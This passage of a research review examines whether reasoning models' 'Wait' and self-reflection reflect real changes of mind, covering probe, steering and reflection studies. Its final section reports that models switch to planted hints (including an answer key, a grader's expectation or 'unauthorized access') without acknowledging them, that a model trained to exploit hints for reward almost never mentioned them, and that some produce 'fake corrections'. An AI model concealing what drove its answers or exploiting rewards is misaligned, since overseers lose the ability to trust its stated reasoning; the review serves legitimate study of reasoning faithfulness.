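In the example, traces with a shift are right 30% of the time and those without one 80% of the time. Yet shifting was the better choice in all ten attempts with a shift, because they would otherwise have failed. A fair test would continue the same half-written trace many times, with and without a change of course. The regression can't make that comparison because it uses only finished traces.

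The study contains some evidence that shifts accompany errors without causing them. In a later experiment, the models attempted the same items a second time. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.7, the second attempt was right 45% of the time when the first had contained a shift and 65% of the time when it had not. The first attempt may have influenced the second, but the simplest explanation is that shifts tend to occur on items that are hard for the model.

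Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero's answers to the same question and found that, on nearly half of the questions, those with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. Like the mathematics results here, this counts against treating "Wait" as a sign that the answer will be right. It doesn't show whether the model would have done worse if it had continued without changing course.

### How far the result reaches

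The study's training changed the models only modestly. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 for Llama, whereas R1-Zero had improved far more on a harder test. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no point in training after which shifts became helpful. Shifts might become helpful with longer or more effective training, but this study could not have shown that.

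The prompts also encouraged the models to reconsider. The crossword prompt instructed the model to begin its next block of reasoning with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if any check failed, and one of its worked examples showed a failed attempt followed by a new reading of the clue. The mathematics prompt instructed the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, and the Rush Hour prompt told it to keep iterating until correct. Some of the recorded shifts may therefore be a model following instructions, or imitating an example, on a task beyond its ability. This makes the low rate in crosswords more striking, because the model rarely produced a shift even with the wording supplied.

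The short output length is a more serious limitation. The mathematics prompt set a hard cap of 750 tokens for the whole output, and the training settings allowed about 300 for the other two tasks. A trace that short has little room for a false start, a change of plan and a full second solution, so a model that changes course halfway through may run out of tokens before the change can help.

To see whether the pattern held for stronger models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on MATH-500, with one attempt per problem at each of two temperatures. At temperature 0, they found shifts in three of R1's 500 traces, two of which ended in a correct answer. At 0.05, they found shifts in two traces, one of which ended correctly. Five traces are far too few to tell whether shifts help R1.

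Even the low rate for R1 is doubtful, because the procedure for finding shifts keeps only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning, very roughly a thousand tokens. That hardly matters for a small model capped at 750 tokens, but R1 often writes many times more than the procedure keeps, and the judge would have missed any shift after the cutoff. GPT-4o shifted more often, in 15 and 11 traces, and was less accurate when it did. But it is not a reasoning model, so its results tell us little about whether reinforcement learning teaches useful changes of course.

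The paper's figures for how often shifts occur do not all agree either. In the main analysis of Qwen2.5-1.5B at temperature 0.7, GPT-4o finds shifts in 2.2% of mathematics traces and 11.4% of Rush Hour traces. A robustness check on the same model at the same temperature uses the word list alone, without judging what follows, and flags 1.2% of mathematics traces and 0.6% of Rush Hour traces. The judge was supposed to confirm shifts only in traces that contained a phrase from the list, so the first pair of figures should not be higher than the second. In both analyses, traces with a shift are no more accurate than the rest, and that conclusion is safer than any particular rate.

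### Shifts and uncertainty

If shifts are symptoms of instability, they should be more common when the model is unsure what to write. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the researchers averaged H over each trace. Higher entropy went with more shifts in crosswords but fewer in mathematics. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a shift by about 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The larger models showed a similar decrease at two of the four temperatures and no clear relation at the others. The mathematics results fit poorly with the idea that shifts are symptoms of instability, although an average over a whole trace could hide a burst of uncertainty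 just before a shift.

Shifts also did not help more when the model was uncertain. Among the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7 points less accurate than those without one, and the gap was 23 points among the other 80%. With the problem held fixed, the regression showed no clear effect of a shift, positive or negative, in the high-entropy group.

### Telling a model to reconsider

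Models change course spontaneously more often in attempts that are going badly. Experimenters can avoid this selection bias by making the model reconsider every time. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recorded an answer to each problem, then queried the model again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across 320,000 pairs of attempts at math problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.45 points on crosswords and by almost nothing on Rush Hour.

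The gain did not extend to every model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 points on a smaller set of pairs, but Llama lost 4. The number of answers that changed in each direction explains the difference:

| Model (mathematics) | First pass correct | Second pass correct | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
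| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

If p is the accuracy of the first pass, r the share of wrong answers that the second pass corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = r(1 − p) − dp

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, r and d are both about 0.23, so reconsidering was as likely to overturn a right answer as to repair a wrong one. Accuracy still rose by about 8 points (0.23 × (1 − 2 × 0.32)) because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With the same r and d, a model that started above 50% would lose accuracy. The gain is therefore no evidence that Qwen2.5-1.5B could tell which of its answers needed reconsidering. Qwen2.5-7B did show some of this ability, since it repaired wrong answers at twice the rate it spoiled right ones.

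The experiment also doesn't show that the cue caused the 8-point gain, because d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare the second pass only with the first, not with a second pass that has a neutral cue or none. A fresh attempt would on average score the same as the first, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. But a second pass that builds on the first also gets a new allowance of tokens, which could let it finish attempts that had run into the 750-token limit, and another chance to put the answer in the required format.

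A smaller test did vary the wording, with cues beginning "Hold on", "Actually" and "Wait", and got similar results. This shows that the particular word matters little. But because all three cues suggested that something might be wrong with the reasoning, the test can't separate the effect of that suggestion from the effect of the extra working.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recommend using the cue when the model is uncertain. In mathematics, the high-entropy fifth of cases gained 15.4 points and the rest 5.8. However, the high-entropy cases started at only 19.7% correct, compared with 35.9% for the others, so they had more errors to repair and fewer right answers to lose. In the small test of wordings, higher entropy strongly predicted a correct second answer. In the much larger set of mathematics attempts, once the regression held the problem and the first result fixed, entropy predicted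 almost nothing for either Qwen model, and for Llama it predicted slightly worse results. Asking an uncertain model to look again may be sensible, but so far the evidence that uncertainty itself makes the second look more useful is mixed.

### Checks after the first answer

The models in that study were small and wrote short traces. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight established reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, including the May 2025 version of R1. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems, from the relatively easy MATH-500 to the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

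They had another language model mark every line where the reasoning model reached a candidate answer, instead of searching for words like "Wait". They treated everything after the first candidate as reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 marked candidates. The team then compared each candidate with the one before it. A reflection is confirmatory if it keeps a right answer or repeats the same wrong one, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. It can also replace one wrong answer with another or change a right answer to a wrong one.

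Over 90% of reflections confirmed an answer the model had already reached, and in most of the models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate answers. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most reflections have nothing to correct. For example, a model might answer 100 problems, get 80 right on the first try, and then check every answer five times, producing 500 reflections. If it corrects three of the 20 wrong answers, only 0.6% of its reflections are corrective, but it has fixed 15% of its errors. The gain in accuracy is a better measure of reflection's usefulness than the share of reflections that are corrective, and a gain of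 3.5 points is worthwhile on a test where most first answers are already right.

A reflection counts as confirmatory if the model substitutes its answer into the original equation and the two sides agree, but also if the model simply restates its answer. Only the substitution could have caught a mistake. Telling the two apart requires seeing what the model does when its answer is wrong. The confirmatory group includes cases in which the model repeated a wrong answer, which are failures of checking. Grouping them with repeated right answers hides how often the checks fail.

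Kang and colleagues' method also doesn't measure corrections made before the first candidate answer. Readers hope that "Wait" marks a switch from a failing approach to a better one, but if the switch comes before any answer, the method counts it as part of the first try. The first try, which Kang and colleagues say matters most, may therefore already contain several changes of course. On harder problems the first candidate came later in the trace, which left more room for such changes. DeepSeek's "aha moment" would also go unmeasured, since the printed excerpt changes course before any answer appears.

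### What models learn from traces full of checks

Models trained on long, reflective traces do very well, which is odd if reflections rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues investigated this by varying the number of reflections in the training data. They selected traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the correct answer appeared as a candidate more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, ending after the first through sixth candidates, and had the original model write a final answer from each cut. Fewer than 0.5% of these final answers differed from the candidate at the cut.

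This gave six data sets, from "cut-at-1" to "cut-at-6". The team trimmed each to 28 million tokens so that none had more training text than the others. Because its traces were longer, the cut-at-6 set covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 in the cut-at-1 set. The team then fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

Training on traces with more reflection gave better models, even with half as many questions. When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on traces cut after the sixth candidate answer scored an average of 4.05 points higher than models trained on traces cut after the first. More accurate first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and what the models did afterwards added only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that later reflections often work through the problem in a different way, so the student model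 is trained on several routes to each answer and gets better at finding one.

The experiment is weaker evidence that training on reflection can't teach correction. All the traces in the six sets solve their problems, including those cut at the first candidate, so the first candidates were right. The extra reflections in cut-at-6 must then mostly return to an answer that was already correct. They contain hardly any examples of a wrong answer being noticed and replaced, so a student trained on them could not be expected to learn much about correction.

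Kang and colleagues also made use of the small effect of reflection by building a method that stops the reasoning once a few plausible candidate answers have appeared. It saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens and reduced accuracy by up to 2.9%. That tradeoff is worthwhile for many purposes, though the lost accuracy is about as large as the whole benefit they had measured from reflection.

### When a second look does damage

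A model can also reach the correct answer, reflect on it unnecessarily and end up wrong. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "Oops moment" and noticed it while applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model Qwen2.5-32B. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check...", brings in a condition about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" that does not belong in the problem, and replaces its correct answer with 15.

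Qwen Pilot describes such moments as prevalent, but its two chosen examples can't establish how often they occur, and neither can DeepSeek's single "aha moment". In all eight of Kang and colleagues' models, final answers were somewhat more accurate than first answers, so more answers must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But in the forced second pass with Llama 3.1-8B, 36,439 answers changed from right to wrong and only 27,106 from wrong to right.

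Reflection may also work less well later in a trace. *FoE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's own reflection removed only a small part of the errors in its reasoning. When the researchers inserted a prompt to tell the model there was an error, the model sometimes found and fixed it, sometimes denied it or left it in place, and sometimes made what they call a "fake correction". Real corrections were the most common response within the first solution, but refusals and fake corrections were more common in later ones. If other models behave the same way, the most useful self-correction happens in the part of the trace that Kang and colleagues count as the first try.

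All of these rates come from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and training can change repair and damage rates a good deal. The clearest demonstration comes from image generation. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model draws a picture from a description, reflects on the result and edits it. Over 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the share of edits that repaired a faulty picture rose from 11% to 38%, and the share of correct pictures that the model damaged fell from 20% to 10%. On a standard test of 553 descriptions, three rounds of reflection added 2 points of accuracy before this training and 11 points after it. The model learned the required format for reflection within the first 50 updates, but most of the improvement in its repairs came later.

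## Whether the model's internal state changes when its text does

Every token a model writes changes its activations, so something inside it always changes when it writes "Wait". The word is evidence of insight only if the change is relevant, such as a shift in the answer the model is heading for or a drop in some internal signal of how well the work is going. Researchers can look for such changes in open models, where they can record the activations at every token.

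In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, the May 2025 version of R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each trace, they estimated which answer the model would give and compared this with what a reader could infer from the text so far. All the questions were multiple choice with four options, because one of four letters is much easier to predict than an arbitrary answer.

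### Three ways to predict the final answer

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to predict the letter the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. A probe that used one token at a time averaged 32% accuracy on R1, barely better than guessing, so they used attention probes, which learn which tokens in the trace so far are informative and combine their activations. The best of these averaged 88% over all positions in the trace. The same kind of probe trained on random letters reached only 28%, which suggests that the probes trained on R1's choices were reading information from its activations and not solving the questions themselves.

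Forced answering needs no training. The researchers cut the trace short, add an end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and record the probability the model gives to each answer letter. This puts the model in an unusual position, because it would normally have kept reasoning. In two mid-sized models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace.

The third measurement uses only the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace up to the same point and named the letter the first model seemed to favor, or answered "N/A". Its instructions were not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

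Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer predicts the final choice well before the text reader can. Most of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose online summary, *Reasoning Theater*, adds that the term does not imply deception, since rewarding a model for right answers gives it no particular incentive to state them early.

To measure performative reasoning, the researchers compared how fast the two kinds of accuracy rise:

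performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of text reader's accuracy|

They fitted a smooth curve, then calculated the slopes at intervals of 5% of the trace. As an invented example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a whole trace, and the text reader's from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so the rate is 0.4.

The rate measures the difference between the two slopes, not the share of traces or tokens that are performative, so it misses a constant gap. If the text reader stayed 30 points behind the probe from start to finish, the rate would be 0, even though the activations would have been more informative than the text throughout. Some of the gap also comes from instructing the text reader to be cautious, since a less cautious reader would have named the answer sooner.

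### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues used two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a broad test of academic knowledge, and most of its questions require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

| Model | Questions | Rate, using the probe | Rate, using forced answers |
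|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the easy questions, the probe could often predict R1's answer from the start of the trace, while the text reader needed more of the text. On the hard ones, both started near chance and improved together, as expected if R1 was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, so the probes might have missed early answers on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering doesn't depend on that training and gives similar rates.

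The team also repeated the MMLU-Redux measurements on four smaller models distilled from R1. Averaged over the trace, the best probe's accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for the one with 32 billion, and 88% for R1 itself. The smallest model's answer was almost unpredictable at the start and became clear mainly in the second half. Boppana and colleagues infer that small models need the trace to solve questions that R1 can answer from memory. This is plausible, but many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to detect the answer at all, possibly because their training was unstable, so worse probes may explain some of the apparent effect of model size.

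Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering after every sentence and found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty. Google's gemma-4-26B settled on its answer after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the test, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a different measure of performative reasoning and reported a rate of 0.016 on MMLU-Redux, compared with 0.527 on tool-use tasks. These rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested and how the rate was measured.

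If the text after the probe becomes confident does not affect the answer, stopping there should not reduce accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this on R1 by taking the probe's prediction as the answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, and 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. Most of the later text on the easy questions was therefore not needed to get the answer. The 3% loss on MMLU-Redux could come from questions where the probe misidentified R1's answer, or where R1 would have gone on to correct a confident wrong answer.

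### Two traces from R1

Boppana and colleagues print an example of each kind of reasoning. The first is a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as the question ends, the probe assigns more than 90% confidence to option B. R1 then writes that it needs to "recall the term" and goes through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence hardly changes. The text looks like careful deliberation, but it had no visible effect on the answer.

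The second question is what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3 for a given list of values. The probe initially favors B, which would be right in Python 2, and its probability for B rises to 90% as R1 works through the options. At step 38, R1 considers the differences between the versions (Python 3 requires parentheses after `print`). The text and the probe's prediction then change to C together.

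The Python trace is about as strong as evidence of a real change of mind gets, because a stated reason, a new answer and a matching shift in the activations appear at about the same point. It also shows why it is risky to treat a confident probe reading as a final decision, since anyone who had stopped R1 when the probe's confidence was at 90% would have recorded the wrong answer. But the two examples were chosen to illustrate a contrast, so they don't show how often a "Wait" in R1's traces resembles one or the other.

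### Second thoughts and confidence

To find out how typical the Python trace is, the team had Gemini mark every inflection point, which they define as a step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered earlier work. They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, 215 qualified.

| Inflection points per step (R1, MMLU-Redux) | Confident traces | Other traces |
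|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Inflection points were a little more than twice as common in the less confident traces. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 inflection points per step in confident traces and 0.096 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points are genuine when they appear.

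The paper's abstract goes further and says that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The figures don't support so strong a claim. R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflection points per step, which implies that the confident traces, in which the probe never dropped below 90%, contained about 28% of all steps and about 15% of the inflection points. The comparison also sorts traces by their level of confidence, not by whether it shifted. A trace that climbs smoothly from 80% to 100% counts as less confident, though it contains no reversal.

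An inflection point is modest evidence that a trace is one of the less confident ones, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Question difficulty may again explain much of this association, since harder questions could produce both low confidence and second thoughts even if no individual "Wait" coincided with a change inside the model.

To test for that coincidence, the researchers checked whether inflection points tended to fall within ten steps of a probe shift, which they defined as a change of at least 20 points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a probe shift as in stretches without one, which would fit a model that first changes its answer internally and then writes about it. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the paper reports that the change in the text tended to come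 before the probe shift, although its appendix also shows reconsiderations following shifts on MMLU-Redux 59% of the time, compared with 35% without a shift. Changing the window or the threshold altered the results considerably.

Goodfire's summary says that inflection points "don't track belief shifts locally". A trace with many second thoughts probably comes from a question the model was less certain about, but a particular "Wait" in it is poor evidence that the model's leading answer changed there.

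### Where in the trace the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues got a sharper picture of timing by looking for the single largest rise in the model's confidence. If p_i is the probability the model gives its leading answer when forced to stop after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest value of

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence over a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually reached its answer abruptly. The researchers had excluded traces in which confidence rose by less than 0.5 overall or the model was right without any reasoning. This guaranteed a substantial rise in each remaining trace, but not that most of it would come in one sentence.

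In many traces, when the model was forced to stop before the boundary, it gave at least one answer with high confidence that it later dropped. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Such reversals are changes of mind by any reasonable behavioral standard. After the boundary, the model kept hedging and rechecking, but its forced answer almost always stayed the same. The same words can therefore accompany a real revision in one part of a trace and no meaningful change in another.

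In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) labeled each "wait" a "rethink" if it came before the largest jump in the probability of the right answer and a "recall" if it came after. They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek and the other, s1.1-32B, on about 1,000 reasoning traces. s1.1-32B used about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but each rethink by the DeepSeek-trained model was about four times as likely to precede a large rise in the right answer's probability. It seems a model can pick up the word from very little data without learning when to use it. But the labels depend only on position, so a rethink may not have contributed to the jump that followed it, and Hwang and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

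Words that signal revision are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to change its answer. Some experimental models do their intermediate work entirely in activations and write only the answer, but their leading answer can still change along the way. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three internal steps and a different one then led for at least three more. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the reversals look more like corrections of a superficial match than random wavering.

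### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Similarly, a thermometer on an office wall may let a visitor predict whether the heating will come on, even if the heating runs on a timer. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

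*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether models use the answers that a probe could read from their activations before the trace began. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction made the models change their final answers, so they were using at least some of what the probe had found. The models then wrote reasoning to go with the new answer, sometimes with invented facts or a conclusion that didn't follow. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a probe could detect whether a model was on the right track in a search problem, but steering along the corresponding directions did not consistently improve the model's reasoning.

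A probe's output may also reflect the name a model is about to write rather than a belief about the answer, because the activations just before a name must contain whatever is needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles where the model mentions several candidates before choosing one. They placed probes just before the first mention of a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to be mentioned 97% of the time. Another, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

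Han and colleagues also ran a test much closer to Boppana and colleagues' test, using Qwen3-8B, MMLU questions and an attention probe that covered the whole trace so far. This time the result reversed, and the probe predicted the final answer far better than the next option to be mentioned. It did well even before the text mentioned any option, which makes it unlikely that the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* were only upcoming words. Han and colleagues could not determine why their two tests differed, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. They still hold that a readable answer does not establish when the model committed to it, and the Python trace supports this view.

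### Directions that produce backtracking

Another group of studies starts from the backtracking itself and looks for what precedes it in the activations. The usual method treats the activations at a token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the points for tokens where some behavior occurs and subtract the average over all tokens:

u = mean(activations at backtracking) − mean(activations overall)

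The result, u, is a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers can test whether u influences the behavior by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is known as steering.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the activations of three models distilled from R1. They used GPT-4o to label the sentences in 500 traces, then computed separate directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. On 50 new tasks, the models abandoned their approach more often when the backtracking direction was added and less often when it was subtracted. Backtracking therefore has an identifiable internal cause. But steering can produce backtracking whether or not the work contains a mistake, so the presence of that cause doesn't guarantee that the model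 has detected one.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined activations from earlier in the text, using the distilled model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The direction that induced backtracking most strongly came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They also computed a direction from the base model's activations as it read the same traces. Adding this direction to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did, but adding it to the base model did not induce backtracking.

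Earlier work found that base models already use words such as "Wait". The base model also had an internal direction that later training connected to backtracking. Ward and colleagues found that this direction does not simply raise the probability of "wait" or "but". They suggest that it represents something more abstract, though it is unclear what. The direction was active throughout ordinary traces, often where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes absent where backtracking occurred. It can cause backtracking but predicts it poorly, so it is probably one of several contributing factors.

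Some internal features are tied more closely to the word "wait" than to any reconsideration. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined 32,768 features in the same distilled model and selected the 50 that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. Strengthening the promoters often produced only strings such as "WaitWait", and the team's best guess is that those features simply contribute to the word. Steering the suppressors had more varied effects, making the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or wrap up, depending on the feature. Most of these observations come from a single problem about prime numbers, so they are tentative.

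### Signals that change before the word

If a model writes "Wait" because it has detected a problem, some sign of the problem should appear before the word. The simplest sign to check is the probability the model gives to its own sentences. Yang and colleagues found that models distilled from R1, which they call "aha" models, tended to give lower probabilities to sentences of self-reflection, such as "Is that possible?", than to sentences that restated the given facts. They interpret this as uncertainty. But there are more ways to phrase a doubt than to repeat a given fact, so the difference would arise even if the model were equally sure of its answer in both places.

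Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) have better evidence in *The Value Axis*, because they derived their signal from a task unrelated to backtracking. They built 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the model had found the rule, they compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the part of a paragraph that satisfied it. The difference gave them a direction along which activations should be high when things are going well.

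They then measured the same direction while Qwen3-8B worked on AIME problems. Its value was lower on average in traces that contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and it dropped sharply right before the phrase. Backtracking became more common when they lowered the value and rarer when they raised it. So in this model, a general signal of progress falls before the text changes course and can influence whether the change happens. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that "Wait" reflects something already present in the model's internal state.

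The signal can be wrong, though. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the signal rose when the copies used it. When asked to use the favored word in the names of variables in a program, the copies wrote fewer comments and explanations, as the original model did when the researchers raised its signal. If an irrelevant word can raise the signal, something irrelevant could presumably also lower it, and the model would then write "Wait" although nothing was wrong.

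Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a similar link in three models with 32 billion parameters. The models proposed answers about eight times per trace on average, but in about 87% of traces they proposed only one distinct answer. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection confirms an existing answer, and it raises the question of what makes a model stop. After each proposal, the team had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then found a direction in its activations that separated high ratings from low ones.

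Adding this confidence direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. A direction that separated final proposals from earlier ones could also change how often the model backtracked, but it hardly affected the confidence the model stated. Confidence therefore seems to influence backtracking and not just be the same thing.

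Steering shows what a signal can do when researchers manipulate it, but the model may rely on that signal much less without steering. Cheng and colleagues also measured the confidence signal in unsteered models. In two of them, it correlated with whether a proposal was the final one, at 0.49 and 0.64. In the third, distilled from R1, that correlation was zero, although the signal was still associated with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Some traces also ended in resignation, with the model writing that it had spent long enough and would go with its current answer.

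## When the trace gives reasons that were not the cause

The reason a model writes for changing its answer may not be what caused the change, even when something inside the model does change along with its text. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favors answer B. The model drops answer C and writes, "Wait, the second premise rules out C." If the model would have kept C without the professor's opinion, then the opinion changed the answer, not the premise, although a reader would think the model had discovered an error. Such text is post-hoc narration, because it presents an answer as the result of deliberation when something else produced it.

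*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) points out that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed can still be faithful, so an early answer does not by itself show that the stated reasons are false. A model might recognize an answer at once and then write out the facts that made it recognizable. To show that the stated reasons are wrong, researchers need to know the real cause, which is easiest when they plant it themselves.

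According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature in a 2023 study. They found that the feature changed models' answers but did not appear in any of the written reasoning.

### Planted hints

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test on reasoning models. Young (2026) summarizes their results in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models. A model answers a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one that favors a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the experimenters conclude that it used the hint and check whether the trace acknowledges it.

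There are six kinds of hint. In Young's wording, one tells the model that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and another that the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation. Others place B in a tag labeled as the answer key, say that the automated grader expects B, or say that B comes from unauthorized access to the answers. The sixth adds no text but moves the target answer to the first position. Young always chose a wrong answer as the target.

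Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model to exploit hints for reward, and the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. Arguing for an answer that the question didn't support may have taken more text. Harder questions could also have produced both longer traces and fewer mentions of the hint. Either way, a long, careful-looking trace was not evidence that the model had disclosed what influenced its answer.

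Later models generally score higher, though the scores vary a lot. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace openly relied on the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with GPT-OSS-120B at 84.9%. But R1 also scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more generous, and that the hosted version of R1 may have changed. Comparing his scores with the original 25% and 39% is therefore a poor way to measure progress. Comparisons within his study are safer. The newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B.

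Young also scored the traces a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three LLM judges. The choice of method matters a great deal for some hints:

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Automated grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
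| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in a tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 points. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace relied on the professor's view to reach its answer. Probably, many traces mention the professor and then present the answer as independently derived. Whether that counts as honest disclosure depends partly on the definition, but such a trace would still mislead readers about why the answer changed.

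The low rate for the model's own earlier answer may be partly an artifact. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with that hint, and some would have moved to the target anyway, because models can be sensitive to any change in a prompt. In those cases, the hint had no effect for the trace to acknowledge. If 2% of all answers moved by accident (an invented figure), that would be about 120 cases, or 18% of the 650 but only 4% of the 3,232 in the top row. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the way a hint is delivered also matters.

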